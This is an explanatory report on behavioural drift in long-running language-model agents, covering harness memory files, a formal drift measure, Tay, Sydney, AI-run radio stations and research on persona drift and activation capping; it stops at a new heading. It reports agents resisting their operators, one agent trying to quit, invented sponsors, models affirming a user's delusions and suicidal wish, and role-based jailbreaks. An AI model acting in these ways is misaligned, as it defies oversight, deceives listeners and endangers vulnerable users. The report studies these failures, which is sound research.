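# Behavioural drift and instability in long-running language-model agents that interact with the public

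## What a long-running public agent is and what counts as drift

A language model produces text by continuing whatever text it receives. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can post messages, edit files and run commands as well as answer. Most people use these models in short chats that start with no earlier conversation. Some agents instead run for weeks or months, keep notes from one conversation to the next, and talk to anyone who approaches them on social media, in chat servers, on air or in shops. Over that time their behaviour can change, which is called behavioural drift. An agent may grow ruder or more flattering, pick up opinions it did not start with, or begin to take orders from strangers.

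Drift is puzzling because the model itself usually does not change. Its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns input text into output text, stay fixed in ordinary use, however many conversations the agent has. The change must therefore come from somewhere else, and following the agent through one turn of its loop shows where.

### One cycle of an agent

OpenClaw is a convenient example because it is free, widely used and keeps most of an agent's memory in plain text files. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025 under another name. It is a harness, meaning software that feeds input to a language model, runs the model's tools and stores its state. OpenClaw doesn't include a model, so the owner chooses one and connects it through OpenClaw to services such as Discord, WhatsApp or email.

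A cycle starts when something, often a message, wakes the agent. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, an adapter for each chat service first puts the message into a standard form with its sender, text and channel. OpenClaw then routes it to a session, one continuing conversation with its own history. It queues each session's messages and processes them one at a time, because processing two at once could corrupt the stored state.

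A timer can also wake the agent. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes a version from May 2026 in which the harness starts a turn every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins. The harness sends the model a standing request to follow a checklist, HEARTBEAT.md, and not to "infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats". If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed acknowledgement, which the harness discards. Later in 2026 the developers turned this heartbeat into an ordinary scheduled job. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes the new version, which still runs every 30 minutes by default but no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md when it runs. Each job instead has a short "scratch" note that the agent can rewrite during one run and see in the next.

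When the agent wakes, the harness assembles a text that has to fit into the context window, the amount a model can read at one time. In OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the components include guidance on tools, a short safety reminder and a list of available skills, followed by the contents of several files from the agent's workspace, the folder where it keeps its notes. The harness also adds the recent conversation. OpenClaw acknowledges that the safety reminder is only advisory; hard limits have to come from tool permissions and from sandboxing, which isolates the agent from the rest of the machine.

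The workspace files do most of the work of making the agent the same agent from one session to the next. The main ones, in the layout that OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* sets out, are these:

| File | What it holds | When it enters the context |
|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | Every session |
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions, including how to use memory | Every session |
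| USER.md | The user's stable preferences, relationships and current projects | Every session, up to 4,000 characters |
| MEMORY.md | Long-term facts, decisions and short summaries | The main, private session only |
| Daily logs (one file per date) | Running notes | Today's and yesterday's at the start of a session; older ones through search |

SOUL.md is an identity file, a stored text that sets out who the agent is and how it should behave. It describes the agent's persona, which is the character the model presents through its tone, values and habits of response. In a group channel, the agent should run with its persona and instructions but without MEMORY.md, its long-term memory, which may contain private facts about the owner. OpenClaw's template for AGENTS.md applies this restriction only to MEMORY.md. It lists recent daily notes among the startup files without the same restriction,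 so the agent could plausibly bring up a stranger's remark the next day in front of a different audience.

Next the model outputs a reply or a tool call. If it calls a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and lets the model continue.

The harness then saves the transcript. The agent may also write to its files. OpenClaw's default instructions direct it to record preferences in USER.md, and decisions, constraints and unfinished business in long-term or daily memory. When a conversation grows too long for the context window, the harness prompts the agent to save anything important to disk, then performs compaction, which replaces old context with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. In *Agents of Chaos*, a study of six OpenClaw agents, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can edit all of its workspace files, including its own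 operating instructions. Whatever it leaves in those files becomes part of its input on the next cycle.

Each cycle can include a lot of past text. According to OpenClaw, a heartbeat that carries the full conversation history uses about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for one that starts in a fresh session. With the full history, nearly all of the model's input is text that it and others wrote earlier.

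An agent can run continuously without acting much on its own initiative. Shapira and colleagues observed agents that ran around the clock for two weeks, four on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while twenty AI researchers talked to them over Discord and email and tried to break them. People started most of the agents' actions. This may be partly because the timers were buggy and often failed to fire, but even after a software update the agents did not use them to pursue goals unless a person gave explicit instructions. This is one laboratory's experience with two models from early 2026, and later models may well show more initiative. Still, it suggests that at least some "autonomous" agents act mainly in response to the people writing to them.

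Shapira and colleagues distinguish an agent's owner, who configures it and can change its permissions, from non-owners, who can talk to it but have no authority over it. In a public deployment, a non-owner can be anyone. The distinction is clear to people but much less clear in the agent's context window, where messages from both groups arrive as text.

### What can change while the weights stay fixed

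A little notation makes the possibilities explicit. Let x be an incoming message and y the agent's response. Let sₜ be everything stored at time t, h the harness with its tools, and M the model. Because models normally pick their words partly at random, the agent has a distribution of possible responses to x and not a single one:

Pₜ(y | x) = M(y | h(sₜ, x))

After the exchange, harness and agent update the store by some rule u:

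sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, xₜ, yₜ)

The distribution of responses to a given message can change only if the text in the stored state (s), the harness and its tools (h), or the model (M) changes. In the second equation, the agent's own output yₜ becomes part of the state that shapes its next output, so a small shift can lead to larger ones. Whether this happens in practice is an empirical question.

OpenClaw's *Memory Overview* says that the model remembers only what is saved to disk and that "there is no hidden state". In principle, then, someone studying drift can save a snapshot, a full copy of the agent's state, and rerun the agent from it. In practice, a snapshot requires more than copying SOUL.md and MEMORY.md, because OpenClaw keeps session transcripts, standing intents and routing settings in a database outside the workspace, and the agent can also write elsewhere on the machine unless the owner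 turns on sandboxing.

### Defining drift

Drift is a lasting change from the agent's baseline that builds up through operation, without a change of weights. The baseline, P₀, is the agent's measured behaviour at the start. Drift has occurred by time t if the distance between the two distributions,

D(Pₜ, P₀),

is larger than sampling noise explains, and if the difference persists. D can be any sensible measure of how far apart two distributions are, from a gap between two percentages to a comparison of whole texts.

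The definition includes a clause about noise because even an unchanged agent can answer the same request differently each time. Suppose an agent refuses an improper request in 10 of 100 trials at launch and in 14 of 100 a month later. The gap is 4 percentage points, but its standard error is about 4.6 points, so there is no reason to think the agent has changed. If the later figure were 30 of 100, the gap would be 20 points with a standard error of about 5.5, and chance would be a poor explanation. A practical way to estimate the noise level is to run two batches of trials from the same baseline snapshot and measure the difference between their results.

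The distance also depends on which messages x are used in the comparison. An agent can drift a long way in how it talks about itself while still booking meetings exactly as before. The definition covers welcome changes as well as harmful ones, so an agent that grows terser over months of chat has drifted even if its owner prefers it that way. People who watch only for harmful changes will miss the early stages of one that develops slowly.

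### Things that look like drift

Several other things can make an agent seem to have drifted, and a screenshot of a strange post cannot tell them apart.

Instability means large or sudden swings in behaviour, whether or not they last. An agent that rants on Tuesday and is its usual self on Wednesday has been unstable. An agent that changes a little every day in the same direction is drifting, and may end up far from where it began without ever producing an alarming post. Measuring drift takes repeated observation over a long period, while one afternoon of erratic behaviour is enough to reveal instability.

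Odd behaviour that an agent has shown since launch is not drift. Models come out of training with quirks, and an identity file can add more. If an agent flattered everyone in its first hour and still does in its tenth week, D is zero and the flattery is a design problem. People often notice such quirks only after the agent has attracted an audience, and then assume that its behaviour has changed. Without a record from launch, nobody can tell whether it has.

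A change of model can look like drift and is easy to miss. OpenClaw lets owners run heartbeats on a cheaper model than the one that handles conversations, and its troubleshooting notes cover a case where a heartbeat left the main session on a smaller model. To someone chatting with that agent, it would seem to have suddenly become less capable. The harness can change as well. Shapira and colleagues upgraded OpenClaw on 10 February 2026, in the middle of their study, so comparing their agents before and after that date would mix the effect of experience with the effect of new software.

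OpenClaw cuts off workspace files that exceed a maximum length, and the default maximum rose from 12,000 characters in its May 2026 documentation to 20,000 in a later version. An agent with 15,000 characters of instructions would have lost the end of them under the old default and regained it under the new one through a harness change, with no edit to the file. If the agent's own additions had pushed the file over the limit, the same loss would count as drift, because the agent's operation caused it. An owner who deliberately rewrites SOUL.md sets a new baseline, which is neither a harness change nor drift.

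The last look-alike is a change in the world. A shop agent that raises its prices after its supplier does is behaving as it always did, in new circumstances. In the notation above, the messages x have changed, but the response to any given x has not. (Machine-learning engineers have long called shifts in a system's inputs "data drift", which is a different use of the word.) Cases are harder to classify when the agent's memory contains news of the change. For example, an agent might become guarded with strangers after a wave of scams. A reasonable test is to give a fresh copy from the baseline snapshot the same facts about the scams and see whether it is just as guarded. If it is, the change in the world explains the difference; if not, something else in the original agent's accumulated state does.

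### Two early cases

Two Microsoft chatbots often serve as the founding examples of this kind of failure. Neither fits the definition well.

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It designed Tay to talk like a 19-year-old American woman and to learn from the people it talked to. Users sent Tay racist and sexist messages, Tay began posting similar material, and Microsoft suspended the account after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets. The company blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. Many of the worst posts came from users telling Tay to repeat after them. A bot that echoes on command will do so from its first minute, so those posts are not evidence that its behaviour changed. Tay wrote other posts, including a denial of the Holocaust, without being told to repeat them. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft built in the echo function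 or Tay learned it, so it is unclear how much Tay's behaviour changed during the day, or how. When Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online a week later, the bot became unstable and got stuck posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second.

"Sydney" was the internal code name of the chat mode that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, using a model from OpenAI. Early users published conversations in which it declared its love for them, argued or made threats. The strangest replies came in long sessions. After the first week, Microsoft reported that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the replies repetitive or push them away from the intended tone, and that the model tended to reflect the user's tone. It then limited sessions to five exchanges, but later loosened the limit. The link with length is well supported, but Microsoft's account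 was based on observing the system in use and did not separate the effect of length from the effects of provocative users or quirks from the model's training.

By the definition above, Sydney's behaviour changed within a conversation, but the change did not last because each new chat started without the text of the old one. The behaviour was also there from launch for anyone who talked long enough, so a baseline of short chats would have missed it and made long chats look like drift. Because nothing carried over between chats, Microsoft could deal with the problem by ending conversations early. If an agent stores its past and rereads it every half hour, ending the conversation does not clear the text that caused the problem.

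## How an agent's own past output shapes what it does next

A long-running agent rereads a lot of its own writing. On a busy chat server, other people supply much of the text, but an agent that posts, broadcasts or works alone can fill most of its context window with its own earlier messages. Those messages then serve as examples of what to write next.

Language models tend to repeat their own output because of how they are trained. A model learns to predict the next word in a huge number of documents, where repetition is a reliable clue. If ten paragraphs have ended with the same line, as in a hymn or a legal form, the eleventh probably will too. The model therefore tends to continue a pattern no matter who started it. When the model starts a pattern itself by chance, each repetition adds another example to the context and makes the next one more likely. Early text generators showed a simple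 form of this effect when they got stuck on a sentence and printed it over and over.

Later training teaches a model to answer as an assistant with a certain character, but the model can still, more subtly, continue patterns in its earlier output. The context marks which earlier messages came from the agent, and they are the most detailed evidence the model has of how this agent talks. An instruction to be witty might take up one sentence, but after a week the context also contains hundreds of messages that show what the agent's wit looks like in practice. If those messages have become formulaic, the model stays in character by continuing the formula. The same can happen with a topic, a mood, a layout or a habit of refusing.

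How strongly an agent's past output shapes what it writes next depends on who else is writing in the conversation. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) estimates how much each message helps predict the other side's next message, beyond what that side's own previous message predicts. Both directions could be measured in 24 conversations between a person and a model. In 20 of these, the model's replies helped less in predicting the person's next message than the person's messages did in predicting the model's next reply. This is weak evidence, because the typical gap was only about 5.5 percentage points and every conversation came from one author. It does fit common experience, since people change the subject and an agent working alone has nobody to do that for it.

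### A worked model of a catchphrase

A small invented model shows why this feedback sometimes fades and sometimes takes over. Suppose a catchphrase appeared in a fraction f of the agent's recent messages, and let the probability that the next message contains it be

p = b + a·f, capped at 1.

Here b is the chance that the model uses the phrase with no example of it in view, and a is how strongly the examples in the context raise that chance. Call it a round when new messages have replaced all the recent ones. The fraction in the next round is then roughly

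fₙ₊₁ = min(1, b + a·fₙ).

If b = 0.01, the phrase turns up by itself once in a hundred messages. With a = 0.8, the fraction rises from 0 to 1%, 1.8% and 2.4% in the first three rounds, and settles at b/(1 − a), which is 5%. With a = 1.2, it rises to 1%, 2.2% and 3.6%, passes half of all messages in the fourteenth round and hits the cap in the seventeenth. After three rounds, the phrase appears in about two of the first agent's messages per hundred and four of the second's, and an observer could not tell from this which agent would go on to hit the cap.

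Small changes in a also have a large effect on how often the phrase ends up appearing. It settles at 10% of messages when a is 0.9, 20% when a is 0.95 and 50% when a is 0.98. From 0.99 upwards, it eventually appears in every message. Two models with similar habits could therefore produce very different output after a month.

Clearing the history sets f to zero but doesn't change a or b. With a = 1.2 the phrase becomes common again, although an owner who clears the history every five rounds can keep it in fewer than 7.5% of messages. Microsoft's cap on the length of Sydney's conversations worked in much the same way. Replacing the model changes a and b but not f, so the new model can temporarily show a habit it would never have developed by itself. If a model with a = 0.8 takes over a history in which every message contains the phrase, it will use the phrase in 81% of its first messages and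 need fourteen rounds to get below 10%.

These numbers are made up, and a real model is more complicated. The strength of the feedback probably varies with the phrase and the rest of the context. There are also thousands of competing phrases, each with a tiny b, so which one catches on may be a matter of chance, even if the model's tendency to start repeating some phrase is quite stable.

### Four radio stations

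Andon Labs' *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (13 May 2026) describes agents that spent months with little input besides their own output. The company launched four internet radio stations in December 2025. Each broadcast around the clock and was run by a model from a different company.

All four agents started with the same prompt, which included the instruction to "develop your own radio personality and turn a profit" and a statement that, as far as they knew, they would broadcast forever. Each received $20, enough for a few songs. The agents could search for and buy music, manage a library, write and edit a programme schedule, and keep a queue of songs and talk running. They could also search the web, read and answer posts on X, take phone calls, and monitor their finances and listener statistics.

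| Station | Models on air |
|---|---|
| Backlink Broadcast ("DJ Gemini") | Gemini 3 Pro, 10–17 December; Gemini 3 Flash, 17 December–28 April; Gemini 3.1 Pro from 30 April |
| Thinking Frequencies ("DJ Claude") | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Claude Opus 4.7 from April |
| Grok and Roll Radio ("DJ Grok") | Earlier Grok, then Grok 4.3 from May |
| OpenAIR ("DJ GPT") | GPT-5.5 at the time of the write-up |

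For most of this time, before the public launch in May, the stations had almost no listeners, according to Shimabukuro (2026), who used ChatGPT to help summarise a later post by the company. This makes the stations a useful test of how an agent's own output affects its behaviour, though they provide little evidence about the effect of crowds.

DJ Gemini started well, introducing "Here Comes the Sun" in its first week with the story of George Harrison writing it in Eric Clapton's garden while skipping a meeting. After about 96 hours, it was running short of material and began pairing historical mass tragedies with grimly ironic songs. It followed the 1970 Bhola cyclone, which killed an estimated 500,000 people, with "Timber" by Pitbull and Kesha. The choice was deliberate, since the model had connected falling trees to the song's lyrics in its written reasoning beforehand.

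The agent began using corporate jargon after Gemini 3 Flash replaced Gemini 3 Pro on 17 December. It talked about "visceral anchors" and "structural recalibration", and on 6 January it first said "Stay in the manifest". It used that phrase 80 times a day by 10 January and 229 times a day by 14 January, or about once every six minutes. By February all its commentary followed one template, with the same paragraph structure, eight show names that rotated with the time of day, and the catchphrase as a sign-off in roughly 99% of segments. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* reports that this continued for 84 days in a row. According to the Swiss news site Watson's *«Unerträglich»* ("Unbearable"), the agent also began calling its listeners "biological processors" and described failed music purchases as a digital blockade by corporations.

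The early counts fit the runaway version of the worked model better than the version that settles. The phrase's daily count rose from about zero to 80 in four days, and four days later it was 229. If the count had been approaching a stable level, its growth would have kept slowing, and the last figure would have been below 160. However, three dates are little evidence, and the agent's daily output may have varied. The agent's programme schedule may also have contributed. The agent wrote the schedule itself, and once it included the eight show names, it would have given the agent the same prompt for the same kind of talk every hour.

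DJ Claude took up a devotional style and later turned to politics. Andon lists Opus 4.7 as the station's current model, but the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 throughout this period. According to The Decoder, the agent seized on news that an officer of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, had shot someone dead in Minneapolis. The agent named the victim on air, condemned the White House and spent the rest of its money on protest songs. The Irish broadcaster Radio Nova quotes it telling listeners, "You still have TIME to refuse orders." The agent also grew interested in unions, strikes and work-life balance, then in its own working conditions, and eventually tried to quit. In a long broadcast on 4 March, it described the system as "designed to keep me performing" and sent listeners to immigration justice organisations.

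The agent found the event that set this off through a web search, but its own earlier broadcasts seem to have contributed more to the weeks of escalation that followed. Andon Labs considers the choice of event "probably arbitrary" and thinks a different news cycle would have led to similar radicalisation over another cause. If that's right, we learn more about the model from its tendency to escalate whatever it takes up than from the particular politics of the broadcasts. Nobody has rerun the station with different news to test this.

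DJ Grok had trouble separating its reasoning from what it said on air. Its broadcasts included LaTeX typesetting code, in particular \boxed{}, a command that models learn to put around the final answer to a maths problem. One segment was just the word "post". For a long stretch, the agent repeated the same weather report about every three minutes. It also announced deals with "xAI sponsors" and "crypto sponsors" that did not exist.

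The \boxed{} habit came from training, but the loop may have kept it going, since a model is more likely to box its next answer when the answers throughout its own history are boxed.

**DJ GPT** did none of this. It spoke in slow prose that resembled short stories, and named producers and release years as a careful music presenter might. The Decoder reports a type-token ratio (different words divided by total words) of 35%, well above the other stations. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, so the comparison is fair only between samples of equal length. The agent mentioned real political figures or bodies 1.3 times a day on average and 11 times on its busiest day, while each of the other stations passed 100 mentions on several days.

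DJ GPT had the same prompt, basic tools and endless schedule as the stations that went wrong, but it stayed varied for about half a year. Rereading its own output evidently isn't enough to make an agent repetitive. DJ GPT's value of a in the worked model may have stayed below 1, at least for the kinds of pattern that Andon counted.

### Separating the model from its history

Each time Andon changed a model, the new one took over a station that already had a history. Behaviour that continued across the change would suggest that this history was shaping it, while an abrupt break would suggest that the behaviour depended on the model.

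The first change of Gemini model seems to have broken with the station's earlier behaviour. On 17 December the station's recent history consisted of warm introductions and disaster stories. Gemini 3 Flash went on to develop jargon that appeared in neither, so the jargon can't have come from that history. But Gemini 3 Pro was on air for only a week, during which it went from charming to macabre, and it might well have developed a formula of its own by January if it had stayed.

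The second Gemini change may support the same answer. If the 84-day run of near-identical segments began in early February, it ended around 28 April, when Gemini 3 Flash went off air. The catchphrase would then have disappeared once a different model was reading the station's history, even though that history was full of it. This inference is based on the dates and assumes that Gemini 3.1 Pro received the old broadcasts, which is unclear.

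Grok's station shows the influence of both the agent's history and the underlying model. Later Grok models picked up catchphrases from the station's earlier broadcasts, as one would expect with a full history. But after Grok 4.3 took over in May, the agent went from talking constantly to hardly speaking. Only about 3% of the new model's 5,404 generated messages, or roughly 160, contained any speech. The history is unlikely to explain this change, since it contained months of constant talk. According to The Decoder, Andon thought the agent sounded more human than ever when it did speak.

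DJ Claude became calmer, too, after Opus 4.7 replaced Haiku 4.5 in April. But Andon also decided that its original software was too simple and moved the stations to the harness that runs its other businesses. Changing the harness affects what an agent reads on each cycle, and therefore how much of its own past it sees. The news had also changed by April. Any of these changes could have caused the improvement.

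A cleaner test would rerun the agent from a snapshot. For DJ Gemini, an experimenter could run both Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro several times from a late April snapshot, then run both again with an empty history. If Flash produced the jargon with either history and 3.1 Pro never did, the cause would be the model. If both models produced it only with the old history, the cause would be the history. A mixed result, in which 3.1 Pro used the catchphrase at first and then dropped it, would be more interesting because the speed of the decline would give an estimate of a.

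Andon ran each model only once, so nobody knows whether a second DJ Gemini would have settled on a different catchphrase or none. The tools also changed during the experiment. Almost all public information about the stations comes from Andon, which chose the highlights from months of audio. Watson reports that Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson cautioned against drawing general conclusions about the models' abilities from this experiment alone. The stations establish only that an agent with a fixed model can fall into a repetitive pattern and stay in it for months without pressure from an audience.

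### Evidence that drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that over a long conversation, a model's distance from its instructions settles around a stable level, which they call a context equilibrium, rather than continuing to grow as people usually assume.

They compare a test model with a reference model, GPT-4.1, at every turn of a conversation. Both receive the same history, and the reference model also gets the original goal. If qₜ is the test model's distribution over possible next words and pₜ the reference model's, the distance is

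Dₜ = KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another. It is zero when the two are identical.

In one task, a model has to rewrite a passage as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and in 100 to 200 words. Over eight turns, the user asks for something more conversational, then a personal anecdote, then still stronger departures from the rules. In the other task, models play customers with fixed goals in τ-bench, a set of simulated conversations with shop and airline agents. The models tested were small to mid-sized open models with 7, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

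The distance moved up and down within a band for each model in both tasks rather than continuing to grow, and on τ-bench it sometimes fell a little towards the end. Reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 of the τ-bench conversations reduced the average distance by 6% to 12%. Another model graded how well the replies fitted the customer's profile and goal, and its average marks rose with the reminders from about 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4.

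Dongre and colleagues explain the pattern with a restoring force, a tendency of large distances to shrink. To test for it in the rewriting task they fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next,

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = c + k·Dₜ.

When k is negative, a large distance tends to be followed by a fall, and the equilibrium, where the expected change is zero, is −c/k. Every estimate of k was negative. Reminders lowered the estimated equilibrium from 20.4 to 17.6 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the estimate rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, although the paper describes such downward shifts as consistent.

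The fitted values are weaker evidence for a restoring force than they look. Rearranging the line gives

Dₜ₊₁ = c + (1 + k)·Dₜ,

so 1 + k is the share of this turn's distance that carries over into the next, much as a does in the catchphrase model. For the larger Llama without reminders, k was −1.05, which makes the carry-over about −0.05. The distance at one turn then says almost nothing about the distance at the next. Pure noise around a fixed level would produce exactly this result with no force pulling anything back. With reminders, the smaller Llama had a k of −2.44 and a carry-over of −1.44, which, taken literally, would mean ever wilder swings and no equilibrium at all. Eight turns allow only seven changes per conversation, so odd estimates of this kind aren't surprising.

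The main observation still holds despite this criticism, since nothing in the data built up over eight turns. But an eight-turn test would have missed DJ Gemini's catchphrase, which first appeared twenty days after the model change.

The reference point for Dₜ is a bigger problem for applying the result to agents. This report defines drift as a change from the agent's own baseline, whereas Dₜ is the distance from a different model that reads the same conversation. If a repetitive history makes both models repetitive in the same way, the distance between them need not increase. GPT-4.1, given hundreds of segments that all end in "Stay in the manifest", would presumably predict the phrase as well, and Dₜ might even fall while the broadcasts became more repetitive.

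So the two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. Models held roughly steady over a few turns when they had a clear goal and another party supplied new material. Over months, with a vague goal and little new material, at least one of the four radio agents collapsed into formulaic output, while another stayed much as it was. The worked model allows for both stability and collapse under the same rule.

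It also suggests when a reminder will help. Suppose a reminder in every round cuts the chance of the catchphrase by 5 percentage points. With a = 0.8, that eliminates the phrase. With a = 1.2, the phrase dies out if it is in fewer than 20% of recent messages when the reminders start, but above 20% it still rises to the cap. Reminders that would work if they started in the first week might therefore be useless if they started in the fifth.

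Real reminders can go wrong in a way that this arithmetic leaves out, because they become part of the text that the model continues. When DJ Claude tried to stop broadcasting, Andon sent it automated messages of encouragement. By then, the agent's history was full of protest against authority. According to The Decoder, it treated the messages as coming from an authority figure and became more defiant.

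### An attractor without an audience

The radio stations don't show whether the model tends to get stuck in a rut or one run was unlucky. Repeating the experiment many times can show which, and Anthropic did so in tests described in its Claude 4 system card, the safety report published with those models in May 2025.

Anthropic let two copies of the same model talk to each other with hardly any instructions. In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness and the nature of their own existence. By thirty turns, most had moved on to cosmic unity and gratitude, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji and, towards the end, nearly blank messages. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor, where an attractor is a pattern that behaviour tends to fall into and stay in.

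The setup is close to an agent alone with its own output, since the same weights produced both sides of the conversation. A plausible explanation is that the model has a mild tendency to agree, to answer warmth with slightly more warmth, and to pursue questions about its own nature. A human partner would usually get bored or change the subject, but a second copy has the same tendencies, so each reply strengthens the last. This would explain the direction of the drift, but the system card's observations do not test it against other explanations.

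The bliss pattern reveals more about the model than "Stay in the manifest" does. Only one station arrived at that catchphrase, and another run might have produced a different one. The Claude conversations started separately and reached nearly the same theme, so the theme must come largely from training. In the worked model, a theme like this would have a fairly high b, because the model brings it up unprompted, and a high a, because the model then amplifies it.

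Later models have also shown it to some extent. DJ Claude's devotional phase took place on Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released in October 2025, and The Decoder remarks that such a phase is "not an entirely new phenomenon at Anthropic". The two may be related, but the phase occurred in one agent with a radio persona and a web browser. That agent later turned to politics, whereas the paired copies tended to stay on the same themes. The station has been steadier on Opus 4.7, although that covers only a few weeks before the write-up and coincides with the other changes at Andon.

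The Claude 4 tests also included conversations between an automated tester and the model, which had been given a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. The bliss pattern appeared within fifty turns in about 13% of these conversations. That is high for conversations meant to be about something else, but far lower than when two copies of the model talked freely. Having a task and a partner with its own goals seems to make the pattern less likely.

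## How the people in a conversation shift a model's character and opinions

A partner who changes the subject can keep an agent from returning to the same themes, but the partner's messages can also change the agent's character. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations, which depend on the whole text so far. A question about a spreadsheet error produces different activations from a message about a failing marriage, and these lead to different kinds of reply.

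A model learns from documents with many kinds of speaker, and to predict the next line it has to estimate who is talking. Its usual estimate is a helpful assistant, but a conversation that reads like one between a prophet and a follower is evidence for a different speaker. Opening instructions can also lose influence as a conversation continues. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which models' attention to these instructions fell after a few turns and they played the assigned character less faithfully.

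### Finding the assistant inside the model

Lu and colleagues looked for the assistant character in the activations of three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They built on persona vectors, a 2025 method for locating a trait such as flattery. The method subtracts the average activations for responses that don't show the trait from the average for responses that do, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a difference in means. Pushing activations along the resulting direction strengthens the trait, and measuring how far they already lie along it shows how strongly the trait is present.

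Lu and colleagues applied the idea to whole characters. They had each model play 275 roles, with 1,200 answers per role, discarded answers that did not fit the role, and averaged the activations of the rest. They then searched for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models it ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, and the model's ordinary assistant answers lay almost at the consultant end. The assistant axis itself is a simple difference,

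v = (average activations as the assistant) − (average activations in the other roles).

To check that the axis affects behaviour, they pushed the models' activations along it. When they told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it in China. When they pushed its activations away from the assistant end of the axis, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

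### Which conversations move a model

Lu and colleagues then had other language models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The three tested models stayed close to their usual position when helping with coding and writing. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, all three moved far from the assistant end, whichever model played the user.

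The pattern was similar for individual messages. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept a model in its assistant character. The model drifted from that character when the user revealed emotional distress, demanded to know what being an AI feels like, or asked for writing in a distinctive voice.

The content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on that message and much less on its previous position. If so, an agent should recover quickly when someone changes the subject. But people tend to stay on a subject for several messages, so the latest message is often similar to earlier ones, and this analysis can't fully separate its effect from theirs.

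Qwen recovered in one of their examples. A user told it to play a broker of insider-trading information, and it answered several unethical requests in that role. After a run of ordinary how-to questions, its activations returned to the assistant range. In half of the reruns, it then refused to help with a fake passport.

Much of what Lu and colleagues call persona drift may therefore be an ordinary response to a changing conversation, whereas drift in the sense used here requires a different response to the same message. Their test of harmful answers comes closer to measuring this. They combined roles with harmless questions to create 2,750 openings, then followed each opening with the same 440 harmful requests. Openings that moved the model further from the assistant end of the axis led to more harmful answers, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52, so position on the axis accounts for roughly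 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. The role also mattered. "Angel" and "demon" lay about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

Some longer conversations had disturbing results. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen hedged at first, but later called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama missed signs of suicidal thinking in a distressed simulated user and endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

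### Limiting the activations

Lu and colleagues tried to prevent such behaviour with activation capping. At selected layers, they replaced the activation h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h lies towards the assistant end and τ is the lowest value allowed. If v has length 1 and τ is 5, an activation at 7 stays where it is and one at 2 moves up to 5. They set τ near the assistant's typical position and capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

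They tested the cap on 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts that tried to get around a model's safeguards by assigning it a harmful role. The cap cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Without the cap, these jailbreaks had worked 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so more than a quarter would probably still succeed with it. The researchers chose the cap's settings based on results from these same tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new jailbreaks.

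There is less evidence that capping helps in ordinary conversations that go wrong. Lu and colleagues replayed a few of them with capping, and the models stopped reinforcing delusions and encouraged isolated users to seek other company. The replays kept the user's original messages, so the simulated user could not react to the better replies. To use capping, an agent's owner would need access to the model's activations, which companies generally don't give to customers who use their models over the internet. None of the three models tested was a frontier model or was trained to reason at length before answering.

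### A shift after coding

Coding may not keep a model's character as steady as the axis results suggest. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied real coding sessions at several points and asked the model in each copy the same off-topic questions, such as its favourite programming language. They compared the answers with those given after meaningless filler of equal length. One model chose Python after real work, but after the filler it said it had no preference. In one session of 9,643 agent steps, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower on a 0–3 scale of assistant-like tone.

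This shift was present at the earliest checkpoint and did not grow over time. When Ding and colleagues extended the test to 57 sessions, the average gap was only 0.165 points, and grading models from five families gave conflicting results on whether the average shift was towards or away from the assistant. Some models shifted much more than others. In a September 2026 addition, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all. Text from an unrelated session had a similar effect, so the cause was probably real working material in general, including tool results and the agent's own messages as well as the person's.

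The two findings are compatible because Lu and colleagues measured activations while the model was coding, whereas Ding and colleagues changed the subject after the coding. An agent might therefore stay businesslike during a task and still chat differently once the task ends.

### Changes in stated opinions and choices

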